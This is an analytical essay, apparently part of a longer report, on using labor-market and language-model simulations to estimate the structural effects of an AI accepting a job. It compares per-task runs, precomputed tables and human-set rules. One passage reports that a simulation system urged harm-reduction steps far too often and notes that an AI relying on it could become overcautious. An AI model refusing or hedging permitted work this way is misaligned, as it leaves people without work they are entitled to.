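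A rule-based model has a finite list of parameters whose values researchers can raise or lower. The list leaves out rules the modeler never wrote. Fofanah's model, for example, has no rule that makes wages respond to unemployment, but anyone can notice this by reading the program. A language model's instructions have no comparable list of parameters. A persona can be reworded in countless ways, the choice between prose and bullets has no numerical scale, and a small change in wording may have a large effect.

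Researchers can still vary the design choices they know about. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated social network 595 times with random combinations of seven settings, including the number of agents, the shape of the network and the language model. The choice of language model mattered most but explained only 9 percent of the variation in how far the agents moved toward consensus. A biased news source had no measurable effect. The effects of some settings depended on the model or the number of agents, so testing settings one at a time would not have predicted the outcome of a run.

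Even this large test covered only part of the problem. Its seven settings allow 1,024 combinations, each run took between 2 and 11 hours on a powerful graphics card, and the test did not vary wording. Ye and colleagues list eight kinds of design choice and five kinds of representation choice for researchers to check, including the order of instructions and the names of agents, but each entry covers an unlimited number of versions. Researchers can test only a sample, so they should report how much results vary across several wordings, as they already do for random seeds.

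## One hiring decision put to a simulation

Every decision in Fofanah's labor market model follows hand-written rules, so there are no instructions to reword. This makes it convenient for testing whether an AI could foresee the effect of a single delegation. In an invented example, a logistics company that needs a bookkeeper asks an AI to do the work instead of hiring someone. Before accepting, the AI uses the model to estimate how many fewer people will have jobs as a result. Fofanah gives no estimate for a single hire, so the AI has to work one out from the published results.

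### The same world without this hire

The AI needs to compare two worlds that differ only in this one hire, so it has to specify what happens to the post if it declines. In Fofanah's model, the supply of AI applicants is practically unlimited, so another AI gets the post and declining changes nothing. Declining can matter only if the company would then give the post to a person, as in this example.

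The hire first deprives one person of a job. That person then looks for work elsewhere, and may fill a vacancy that would have stayed open or beat another applicant to a job. The AI needs the difference in total human employment after all of this has happened.

The published results compare a market with a whole AI workforce to a market with none. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) distinguishes the global treatment effect, which is the average effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one, from the indirect effect, which is what changing one individual's treatment does to everyone else. An AI considering a single post needs an estimate of the indirect effect, but the published figures cover only the global effect.

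### The average effect of an AI hire

A quick way to estimate the effect of one AI hire is to divide the total loss of human jobs by the number of AI workers. In the main version of the model, about 203 people have jobs after AI arrives, and AI workers hold about 107 posts, or 34.5 percent of those filled. Human employment is 12.2 jobs lower than without AI, so the average loss is 12.2 / 107, or about 0.11 jobs per AI hire. On this estimate, it takes about nine AI hires to reduce human employment by one.

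The table repeats the calculation for the other elasticities of demand, assuming that firms fill nearly all their positions.

| Elasticity of demand | Posts held by AI | Fewer people employed | Jobs lost per AI post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 105 | 21.6 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 107 | 12.2 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 112 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 117 | 0.8 | 0.007 |

The highest figure is thirty times the lowest, and the lowest may be zero, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the total at an elasticity of 8 runs from 2.0 fewer people employed to 0.4 more. If the AI had a rule to decline any post that reduces human employment by more than 0.1 jobs, it would decline at the two lower elasticities and accept at the two higher ones.

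The effect also changes over time, which the averages don't show. In the period when AI arrives, unemployment is 8.3 percentage points higher than without it, or about 25 people. AI workers hold fewer than 107 posts then, so the average loss is at least 0.23 jobs per AI-held post, twice the figure for the whole run.

### Why the next hire may not be average

If AI workers entered the market one at a time, their separate effects would add up to 12.2 lost jobs, an average of 0.11 per hire. That average could come from 12 hires that each eliminate a job and 95 that eliminate none.

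Philosophers have debated this problem for consumers. Peter Singer and others argued that one purchase of a factory-farmed chicken has the same expected effect as the average purchase, because a small chance of triggering a large order makes up for the purchases that trigger nothing. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies with the example of a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he sold more than 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that one more purchase will not change how many he prints, so its expected effect is close to zero, even though a large enough rise in sales would add 5,000 shirts.

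Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept that such cases are possible but argue that real shoppers rarely know so much. They use an estimate that a million extra purchases lead to about 760,000 extra chickens, or 0.76 per purchase. Suppose a shopper's uncertainty about total sales follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 million. The chance that sales fall within any range one million wide is then at most about 4 percent. Even if producers respond only at a few thresholds, the shopper does not know how close sales are to a threshold. They calculate that the expected effect of a single purchase is at least 0.76 − 0.04 × 2 = 0.68 chickens, where 2 is a generous upper limit on the response per purchase.

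By the same reasoning, the expected loss is 0.11 jobs for an AI that could equally well be any of the 107 hires. But the AI in the example has the further information that a person would have held its post, which makes its case unusual.

Most AI workers in the model hold positions that no person would have held. Without AI, about 215 people have jobs and about 35 of the 250 positions are empty. With AI, firms have 312 positions and fill nearly all of them. AI workers hold 107 of these, of which about 62 are accounted for by positions that firms added, about 33 by positions that would have been empty, and only about 12 by lower human employment. These are net figures, since both people and AI workers change positions during a run.

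The average is low because it includes all three groups. An AI that takes a post from a person initially removes one job, and the loss shrinks only if that person, or someone further down the chain, fills a vacancy that would otherwise have stayed empty. The model has hardly any such vacancies once AI has arrived, so the loss could stay close to one job until the post next becomes free. The new positions don't reduce this loss, because firms add them in response to the low price of AI, and one AI declining a post doesn't change that price.

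The effect of this hire could therefore range from zero, if another AI would have taken the post, to nearly one, and the average of 0.11 matches neither case.

### How many runs one hire would take

The AI could simulate its own hire directly instead of relying on the average. It would run the model twice with the same seed, once with itself in the post and once with a person, and repeat this with many seeds. But employment varies from run to run by much more than one hire could change it.

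Fofanah's 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in human employment runs from 10.5 to 13.9, or 1.7 either side of the middle. With 30 pairs of runs, a 95 percent interval extends 2.045 standard errors each way, so the standard deviation of the difference between paired runs is

1.7 / 2.045 × √30 ≈ 4.55 jobs

This is about 40 times the average effect of one hire. The number of pairs needed also depends on statistical power, which is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. Secchi and Seri (2016), in *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models*, report that researchers most commonly accept a power of 80 percent. To detect an effect of 0.114 jobs with that power at the usual 5 percent significance level, the AI would need

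((1.96 + 0.84) × 4.55 / 0.114)² ≈ 12,500 pairs of runs

Secchi and Seri consider the usual standard too lax for simulations, where extra runs are often easy to add, and recommend a power of at least 95 percent at the 1 percent level. That would take about 28,000 pairs. If the elasticity is 8, even the usual standard requires about 1.7 million pairs. Detecting an effect close to one whole job would take only about 160.

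Running 12,500 pairs may be practical with a small rule-based model, but probably not with language-model agents. The fastest runs in *The Silicon Society Cookbook* took two hours on a powerful graphics card, and at that speed the 25,000 runs would take one card nearly six years. Even with 12,500 pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.08 jobs, so an estimate of 0.11 could mean anything from 0.03 to 0.19.

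All these figures assume that one hire leaves as much noise in the comparison as the arrival of the whole AI workforce. This is less pessimistic than it may seem, because in many programs changing a single hire also changes unrelated events in the run, even with the same seed. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why with a simple infection model. The seed fixes a list of random numbers, and the program uses them in order. The first number determines whether person 1 catches the infection. If so, the second determines when symptoms begin and the third determines whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, there are no symptoms to schedule, so the second number determines whether person 2 is infected. Person 2 may then fall ill in one run and stay healthy in the other, although their risk is the same in both.

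One hire can have the same effect in a simulated labor market. If the bookkeeper who was not hired applies for one more job, every later event may use a different random number, so people at unrelated firms will lose or find jobs for no economic reason.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence of this from a simulation of treatment to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth. With a single list of random numbers, paired runs were no more alike when the treatment reached 10 percent of mothers than when it reached 90 percent. The assumption is therefore reasonable for a program that only shares seeds, and Fofanah describes no matching beyond pairing runs by seed.

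Klein and colleagues solve the problem by tying each random number to a particular decision, agent and time step, so that a change in one person's life does not alter the random numbers used for anyone else. For maternal deaths, this reduced the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 38 at 10 percent coverage and by a factor of 3 at 90 percent. The method helps most with small changes, so it may suit a single hire. A 38-fold reduction would leave about 330 of the 12,500 pairs.

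Matching may help less over longer periods, however. In a simulation of male circumcision to prevent HIV, estimating the infections averted over five years took 24 times as many runs without matching as with it. The ratio fell to 2.3 over 20 years and 1.4 over 50, as the consequences reached most of the population. Structural effects are lasting by definition, so matching may help least in estimating them.

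Matching also requires deciding which events count as the same. If the rejected bookkeeper applies to another company, the interview's random number could be tied to the opening, whoever applies, or to this applicant at this company. If it is tied to the opening, the two runs can share it even if the applicants differ. If it is tied to the applicant and company, an interview that happens in only one run has no counterpart in the other. Buffalo and colleagues discuss the same choice for patients who see a different nurse, and conclude that the modeler has to make it because no program can.

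### What more runs cannot settle

Running the simulation millions of times at each elasticity would remove nearly all the sampling noise from the four averages in the table, but it would not show the AI which average applied to the company's customers.

Estimating the elasticity from data might help, but estimation has limits. *No Free Lunch when Estimating Simulation Parameters* compared methods for inferring the parameters of agent-based models from their output. Half of the models could not be fully identified, meaning that their output was not enough to determine every parameter. Every method also failed to recover at least one identifiable parameter. Choosing the right method improved the estimates more than quadrupling the number of model runs did.

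Even with the correct elasticity, the simulation's rules might be wrong. For example, a model without Fofanah's fixed wages might produce a different result for the same hire.

This affects how the AI should report its result. After 12,500 pairs of runs, it could truthfully tell the company that the estimate is 0.11 jobs with a margin of error of 0.08. The company would probably conclude that the true figure is almost certainly below 0.2. But an elasticity of 1.5 is enough to put the average above the margin of error.

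### When one delegation could tip the balance

In some populations, a single act has a very large effect. In the threshold example with 100 people, a slight change in one person's willingness to delegate determines whether one person delegates or all 100 do. If the logistics company's competitors are waiting for one more firm to hand its bookkeeping to AI, this hire could set off hundreds of others.

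The AI could account for a possible tipping point without knowing whether it is at one. Suppose 1,000 companies would eventually follow. If the chance that this hire leads them to do so is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of further delegations is 0.1, which hardly matters next to the hire itself. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected number is 10, and the indirect effect matters much more than the direct one. The decision depends on a small probability that the AI has little basis for estimating.

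A survey of the companies might not help, because managers could hide their intentions. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why major revolutions have taken people by surprise. People who dislike their government tend to hide this while the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems secure can lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. Managers could similarly insist in public on human bookkeepers while privately waiting for others to go first.

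Another approach is to look for signs that a system is losing stability. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, review two decades of research on such signs. Many of them work because a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances. Suppose the release of a new AI model raises the share of bookkeeping posts that go to AI by 10 percentage points above its usual level. If half of the excess disappears each month, less than 0.2 points remain after six months. If only a tenth disappears each month, more than 5 points remain, which could be a warning.

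Most of the early warnings in the case studies that Dakos and colleagues reviewed performed well. But they require repeated measurements of the whole system, or of many places at once, and an AI that handles one vacancy has neither. Similar signs can appear before smooth changes, so a warning does not prove that a sudden shift is coming. The signs work mainly in systems that drift gradually toward a tipping point. Dakos and colleagues expect little warning when a chance disturbance pushes a system past that point, and a single hire that sets off hundreds of others would be such a disturbance.

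### What the AI in the example cannot observe

The company could supply some of the missing information, such as sales records that might show how its customers respond to prices. But the AI could not learn from the company's hiring files how many other bookkeeping jobs are open nearby, whether the rejected applicant could change occupations, or whether that person had found work a month later. A labor ministry might have some of this information.

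The AI handling one company's vacancy also doesn't know how many other companies are making the same choice, or what other AI systems and other copies of itself are doing there. The first AI bookkeeper in a city with many vacancies may put nobody out of work, but the five-hundredth may leave someone unemployed. Isaacs and colleagues argue that this ignorance makes the average a reasonable guess, but it also prevents the AI from improving on that guess when its own situation is unusual.

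Another gap is that the model measures jobs, which are only one part of human influence, and the two can change separately. At an elasticity of 8, human employment hardly falls, yet AI workers hold 32 percent of the filled posts. If people's influence depends on how much firms need them, it has changed about as much in this market as in one with an elasticity of 1.5, where AI workers hold 36 percent.

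No existing measure of influence fills this gap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence, but it is a conceptual shorthand that leaves open how influence is distributed among people. *Who's in Charge?* measures only the disempowerment of individual users, which is easier to study. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a more exact definition:

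disempowerment = value attainable without the AI − expected value attained with it

Both values refer to the person's original goals. The definition covers one person who takes advice from one AI. It could therefore describe a manager who relies too heavily on the AI bookkeeper, but it does not cover the applicant who never got the job.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) does include a third party. It simulates an AI assistant helping one user in a small grid world shared with a bystander. The bystander lost power in 96 percent of the generated worlds when a highly capable assistant tried to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, and in 27 percent when the assistant tried to increase the user's power. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

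The roles match the hiring example well, with the company as the user and the rejected applicant as the bystander. But the grid has no wages, vacancies or competing firms, so its percentages don't measure how much influence one bookkeeper loses. To estimate this, an AI would need a simulated labor market like Fofanah's that also tracked who can still affect decisions, and data on how that influence changes when a person loses a job.

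## A shared rule for many AI instances put to a simulation

The AI bookkeeper could hardly detect the effect of its own hire, but thousands of other running copies of its model, called instances, may be answering similar requests at other companies. They have the same training, so they will often give the same answer. When one of them takes a bookkeeping post, it is in effect following a rule that the others follow too. It is therefore natural to simulate the rule rather than one hire.

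### Why a rule is easier to test than one hire

In the main version of Fofanah's model, AI workers hold about 107 posts and human employment is 12.2 jobs lower. Thirty pairs of runs were plenty to detect this drop, since the estimate is nearly 15 times its standard error. Detecting the average effect of one hire would take about 12,500 pairs. The rule's effect is 107 times as large, so detecting it takes about 107² ≈ 11,400 times fewer pairs.

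Simulating a rule also means we don't have to ask whether a particular hire is typical. Fofanah's comparison of markets with and without AI workers was not suited to studying a single hire, but it is suited to studying a rule that every AI worker follows.

A developer would more likely consider a rule between these extremes, and two of Fofanah's other tests are equivalent to such rules. In one, each AI worker applies for one opening per period instead of five. In the other, firing is so expensive that no firm dismisses anyone, which has the same result as AI workers refusing to take a job that a person already holds. The table gives the rise in unemployment, in percentage points, when the elasticity of demand is 2.

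| Rule that every AI worker follows | AI costs 70% of the wage | AI costs as much as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Apply for five openings per period and take any post | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Apply for one opening per period | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Never replace a person who holds the job | 1.7 | 9.2 |

The 1.7 corresponds to a loss of 5.0 jobs among 300 people. When AI costs as much as a person, firms dismiss nobody even without the rule against replacing people, so the rule changes nothing.

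When AI is cheap, the seemingly considerate rule of applying for fewer jobs does more harm. AI workers move into the new positions more slowly, and firms use those still waiting to replace existing staff. Dismissals rise from about 22 to 40 per run. Few developers would have guessed this, and 30 pairs of runs were enough to show it. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including fixed wages, but the simulation at least makes the comparison possible.

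### Who else follows the rule

Instances facing the same conditions would all get the same answer from the simulation, so they don't each need to run it. A developer or a public body, such as a labor ministry, could run it once and would have a better overview than any single instance.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a similar reason for some of its instructions to them. Askell and Carlsmith explain in *Claude's Constitution* that the company can see patterns across many interactions that may not be visible in a single conversation. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules fail to anticipate every situation, but they consider rules sensible where errors would be very serious, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. Structural effects meet the second condition, because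 even an instance with excellent judgment cannot see the combined effect of all the instances.

The same document asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has always required. A whole army's refusal to fire on protesters changes the outcome even though one soldier's refusal may change nothing, so calculating the effect of a single soldier's refusal would miss the point of refusing.

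However, a developer controls only its own models. When screening in Fofanah's market wrongly rejected 15 percent of AI applications, other AI applicants filled the posts. Unemployment after AI arrived was 32.4 percent with these rejections and 32.1 percent without them, a difference within the range of chance. A developer that supplied 15 percent of the AI applicants and told them all to decline would probably have as little effect on unemployment, because its customers would switch to a competitor. The same rule could have a large effect if a law applied it to every developer.

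A simulation of a rule therefore has to include the share of AI systems that follow it. The rule's effect need not grow in proportion to that share, and it can change direction as the share increases.

### The same warning for people and for AI agents

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, ran an experiment that shows how strongly a shared message can align the choices of AI agents. In each round of their game, every player chooses one of two identical roads. If n of the N players take a road, the trip on it lasts

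20 + 80 · n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone a trip of 60 minutes, and if everyone takes the same road, the trip lasts 100.

In the main tests, 50 agents played 60 rounds. Each agent was a separate call to the language model GPT-5.4 mini and was given the roads it had taken and its travel times for the previous five days. Ezaki and colleagues varied the message that all the agents received each day.

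| Daily message | Average trip, minutes |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | 95 |

With the warning, about 96 percent of the agents crowded onto one road. An agent on that road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but few did, and all ten populations were still crowded onto one road after 100 rounds. Most of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding them. The agents kept the other road nearly empty by avoiding it as if others were about to fill it.

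People in groups of 20 averaged 62 minutes per trip whether they received yesterday's travel times or the tip with the warning, about what they would have averaged if they had all tossed coins. GPT agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices largely balanced out. Although the agents had different travel histories and slightly different descriptions, 98 of 100 followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people.

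In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, and everyone received the tip with the warning.

| Agents among the 20 players | People's average trip, minutes | Agents' average trip, minutes | How often people took the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |

As agents made up more of the participants, people increasingly chose the road that the agents avoided. The agents hardly ever chose it, although they had the same information about their own past trips as people had about theirs.

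If a navigation company had tested the warning on human volunteers, or on a simulation that imitated them perfectly, it would have expected trips of 62 minutes. If all its customers had then let the same language model choose their routes, the trips would have taken 96 minutes. The simulation would have been wrong because copies of one model make correlated choices when given identical advice, and people do not choose that way.

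The size of the error depends on the model. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash away from the recommended road, but it lengthened their trips by only about 3 and 5 minutes. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5.4 mini's trips took 70 to 75 minutes instead of 92. At its default setting, the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded onto one road even without the warning. All the instructions told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another. The experiment therefore gives no general figure for the harm from correlated choices.

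The simulation does show that the effect of a message can reverse as more agents receive it. Ezaki and colleagues gave the tip with the warning to some of 20 agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. Trips took 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when five did, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. The warning would have looked helpful in a trial that gave it to only five agents.

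In a simulated labor market, then, the AI workers should be copies of the actual model, with the instructions they would really receive. Language models' lack of variation is a flaw when they stand in for people, but a simulation of AI workers has to reproduce it, because the real workers would also be copies of one model.

### Simulations that already inform decisions

Companies have begun to consult simulated people before they change a product. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve cases in which industry partners asked a question and language models played the customers, patients or employees concerned. One partner wanted to know how clients would react to new contract terms. Simulated clients accepted revised payment and liability terms 17 percentage points more often than revised liability terms alone.

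Nobody compared the simulated reactions with those of real clients, so it is unclear whether the partner would have decided better with the simulation than without it. Three language models favored the same version, but when Zhu and colleagues removed the descriptions of the clients, the preference shifted to 15.5 points in the other direction. Other parts of the instructions changed as well, so the missing descriptions may not be the only cause. Zhu and colleagues present their findings as ideas to test on real users and do not claim that the recommended changes would help those users.

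Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026), in *Augur*, tested whether a simulation improves decisions. They collected 50 real product and policy changes and recorded whether the organization released each one, revised it, delayed it, limited it to certain groups, or added measures to reduce the harm. They asked four language models to name each outcome, first from the title of the change alone and then with the reactions of simulated people as well. They decided beforehand that the simulation would count as helpful only if it raised accuracy by an average of at least 6 percentage points and helped most of the models.

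The average gain was 5.5 points, so the simulation narrowly failed the test. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 46 to 66 percent with the simulation, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 84 to 80. The simulated people were based on documents about each change that the models did not see in the first condition, so the gain may have come more from the documents than from the simulation. The benchmark also records what organizations did, which may not have been the best decision. Opus 4.8 helped check the recorded outcomes, and it may have memorized some of them, since it scored 84 percent from titles alone.

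Running the complete system made the decisions worse. Its three versions were accurate in 40, 36 and 14 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The system recommended measures to reduce harm in 62 to 80 percent of cases, but such measures were the real outcome in only 20 percent. An AI that consulted such a system before every task could become far too cautious.

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026), the language model GPT-5 nano played the mayor of a city of one million people and chose each week how far to restrict businesses. A standard epidemic model then calculated the infections for the next seven days, and this cycle repeated for a simulated year.

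The mayor never ran the epidemic model to compare its options. In some runs, its instructions included a paragraph explaining how infections lead to more infections and how restrictions slow them down. With this paragraph, the mayor acted earlier and the city had about a third fewer cases. Averaging the decisions of ten copies helped only when the copies had the paragraph. In the simpler version of the epidemic, ten copies without it led to about a third more cases than a single mayor, while ten copies with it halved the number.

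Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan compared the mayor who had the paragraph with the same mayor without it, in the same simulated city, but not with human officials. They counted infections but not economic damage, so closing everything from the start would have scored even better. The paragraph also described the simulated epidemic correctly, and nobody can yet write an equally reliable one about the structural effects of delegation. Still, the result suggests that an AI may benefit from a short explanation of what researchers learned from a simulation, without running the simulation itself.

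### Three ways to use a simulation

An AI's decisions about delegation could draw on a simulation in three ways:

- *A live run for each task.* The AI runs a simulation whenever someone offers it a task, and then decides whether to accept.
- *A table prepared in advance.* A developer or public body runs the simulation for many combinations of conditions and assigns each a warning level. The AI looks up its case and then accepts the task, tells the customer about the likely effects, or asks a person to decide.
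- *Evidence for a rule that people set.* Officials or the developer's staff study the simulation along with other evidence and decide what the AI may do. The AI follows the rule and consults no simulation.

Live runs are slow and expensive. The complete system that Khedar and colleagues tested typically took between 150 and 422 seconds per case, depending on the version. At 150 seconds each, 10,000 tasks run one after another would take about 17 days.

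Larger populations take longer still. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 million Chinese households deciding whether to borrow for a large purchase, once with a limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000. The 24 million choices took just under four hours on 14 graphics cards. A customer who wants a bookkeeper will not wait that long, but at the same speed a developer could fill a table of 48 conditions in about four days. The simulation reached that speed by using a small, specially trained model to make the choices and by leaving out any effect of one household on another, so one family's debts could not reduce another's income.

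A rule-based labor market needs far fewer runs. A table for Fofanah's model with four elasticities, four AI prices and three rules would have 48 entries. At 30 pairs of runs per entry, it would take 1,440 pairs, less than an eighth of the number needed to estimate the average effect of a single hire.

A rule set by people needs no more computing than a table, but people may deliberate for months, and conditions can change in the meantime. In Fofanah's market, limiting AI workers to one application per period slightly reduces unemployment when AI costs as much as a person, but increases it when AI costs 70 percent as much. If a government adopted this limit while AI was expensive, and AI had become cheaper by the time the limit took effect, the limit could increase unemployment. A table could list a different answer for each price, but someone would have to keep track of the price.

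A large or fast simulation can still be inaccurate. The model that made the household choices in *S²-MAS* was only 2.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's real answers to financial questions than always giving the most common answer. In a separate study, a larger model's forecast of average household spending was 19.7 percent too low. The language of the instructions mattered even more. In a smaller test, raising the purchase limit by half increased average spending by 17,148 yuan with English instructions but by only 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones.

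If an error like that entered a table, every instance would act on it. Live runs might not avoid the problem, since instances that use the same simulator share its mistakes. *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (2026) adds that an unrealistic simulator can inject "noise instead of knowledge" into a language model's reasoning. Choosing the simulator that forecasts best may not help either. In the strategy game of *CivWorldBench* (2026), language models advised other agents, and Opus and Sol improved those agents' decisions more than Kimi did, despite scoring lower on one forecasting test. An advantage of a table is that its makers can audit each entry for robustness before any AI relies on it, which they could not do for a live run in the minutes before a decision.

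A table can also change the conditions it describes. Suppose it gives bookkeeping a high warning level and payroll a low one. Thousands of instances then decline bookkeeping and accept payroll, and the number of AI workers in payroll soon exceeds what the simulation assumed. The road-choice experiment had the same problem, with roads in place of occupations. The developer would have to simulate AI workers that read the table, revise the warnings, and repeat this until the warnings fit the behavior they cause, which might never happen.

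The three ways also differ in who can challenge the result. A live run takes place inside one company, and the rejected applicant would probably never learn of it. A developer could publish a table, but a trade union could not tell from the numbers alone what to object to. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) proposes a remedy for simulators in general. Its system lists a simulator's assumptions, traces how each one leads to the result, and reruns the simulation with an assumption changed. If a model predicts that closing schools will reduce infections, for example, a critic can find out whether this depends on the assumed amount of contact between children. A union could similarly ask for Fofanah's table to be recalculated with wages that respond to unemployment.

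*Human-Simulation Interaction* (Chen, 2026) argues that better accuracy alone cannot earn trust in policy simulations, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Chen objects to systems that give authoritative answers and wants users to explore what might happen under different assumptions. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this kind, which lets policymakers intervene in a running simulation of language-model agents and compare the resulting branches. Such a tool helps the people who use it, but bookkeepers would need a further right, such as the right to a public consultation before the rule takes effect.

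The case for rules set by people is strongest where structural effects are at stake, because a simulation can't settle how many lost jobs are acceptable in return for cheaper services. A table is a practical way to apply that decision to different prices and industries, as long as the people responsible for the rule also approve the warning levels. Live runs work better for narrower questions whose answers the customer can check afterward, such as how a company's own clients will react to an AI that answers their calls.
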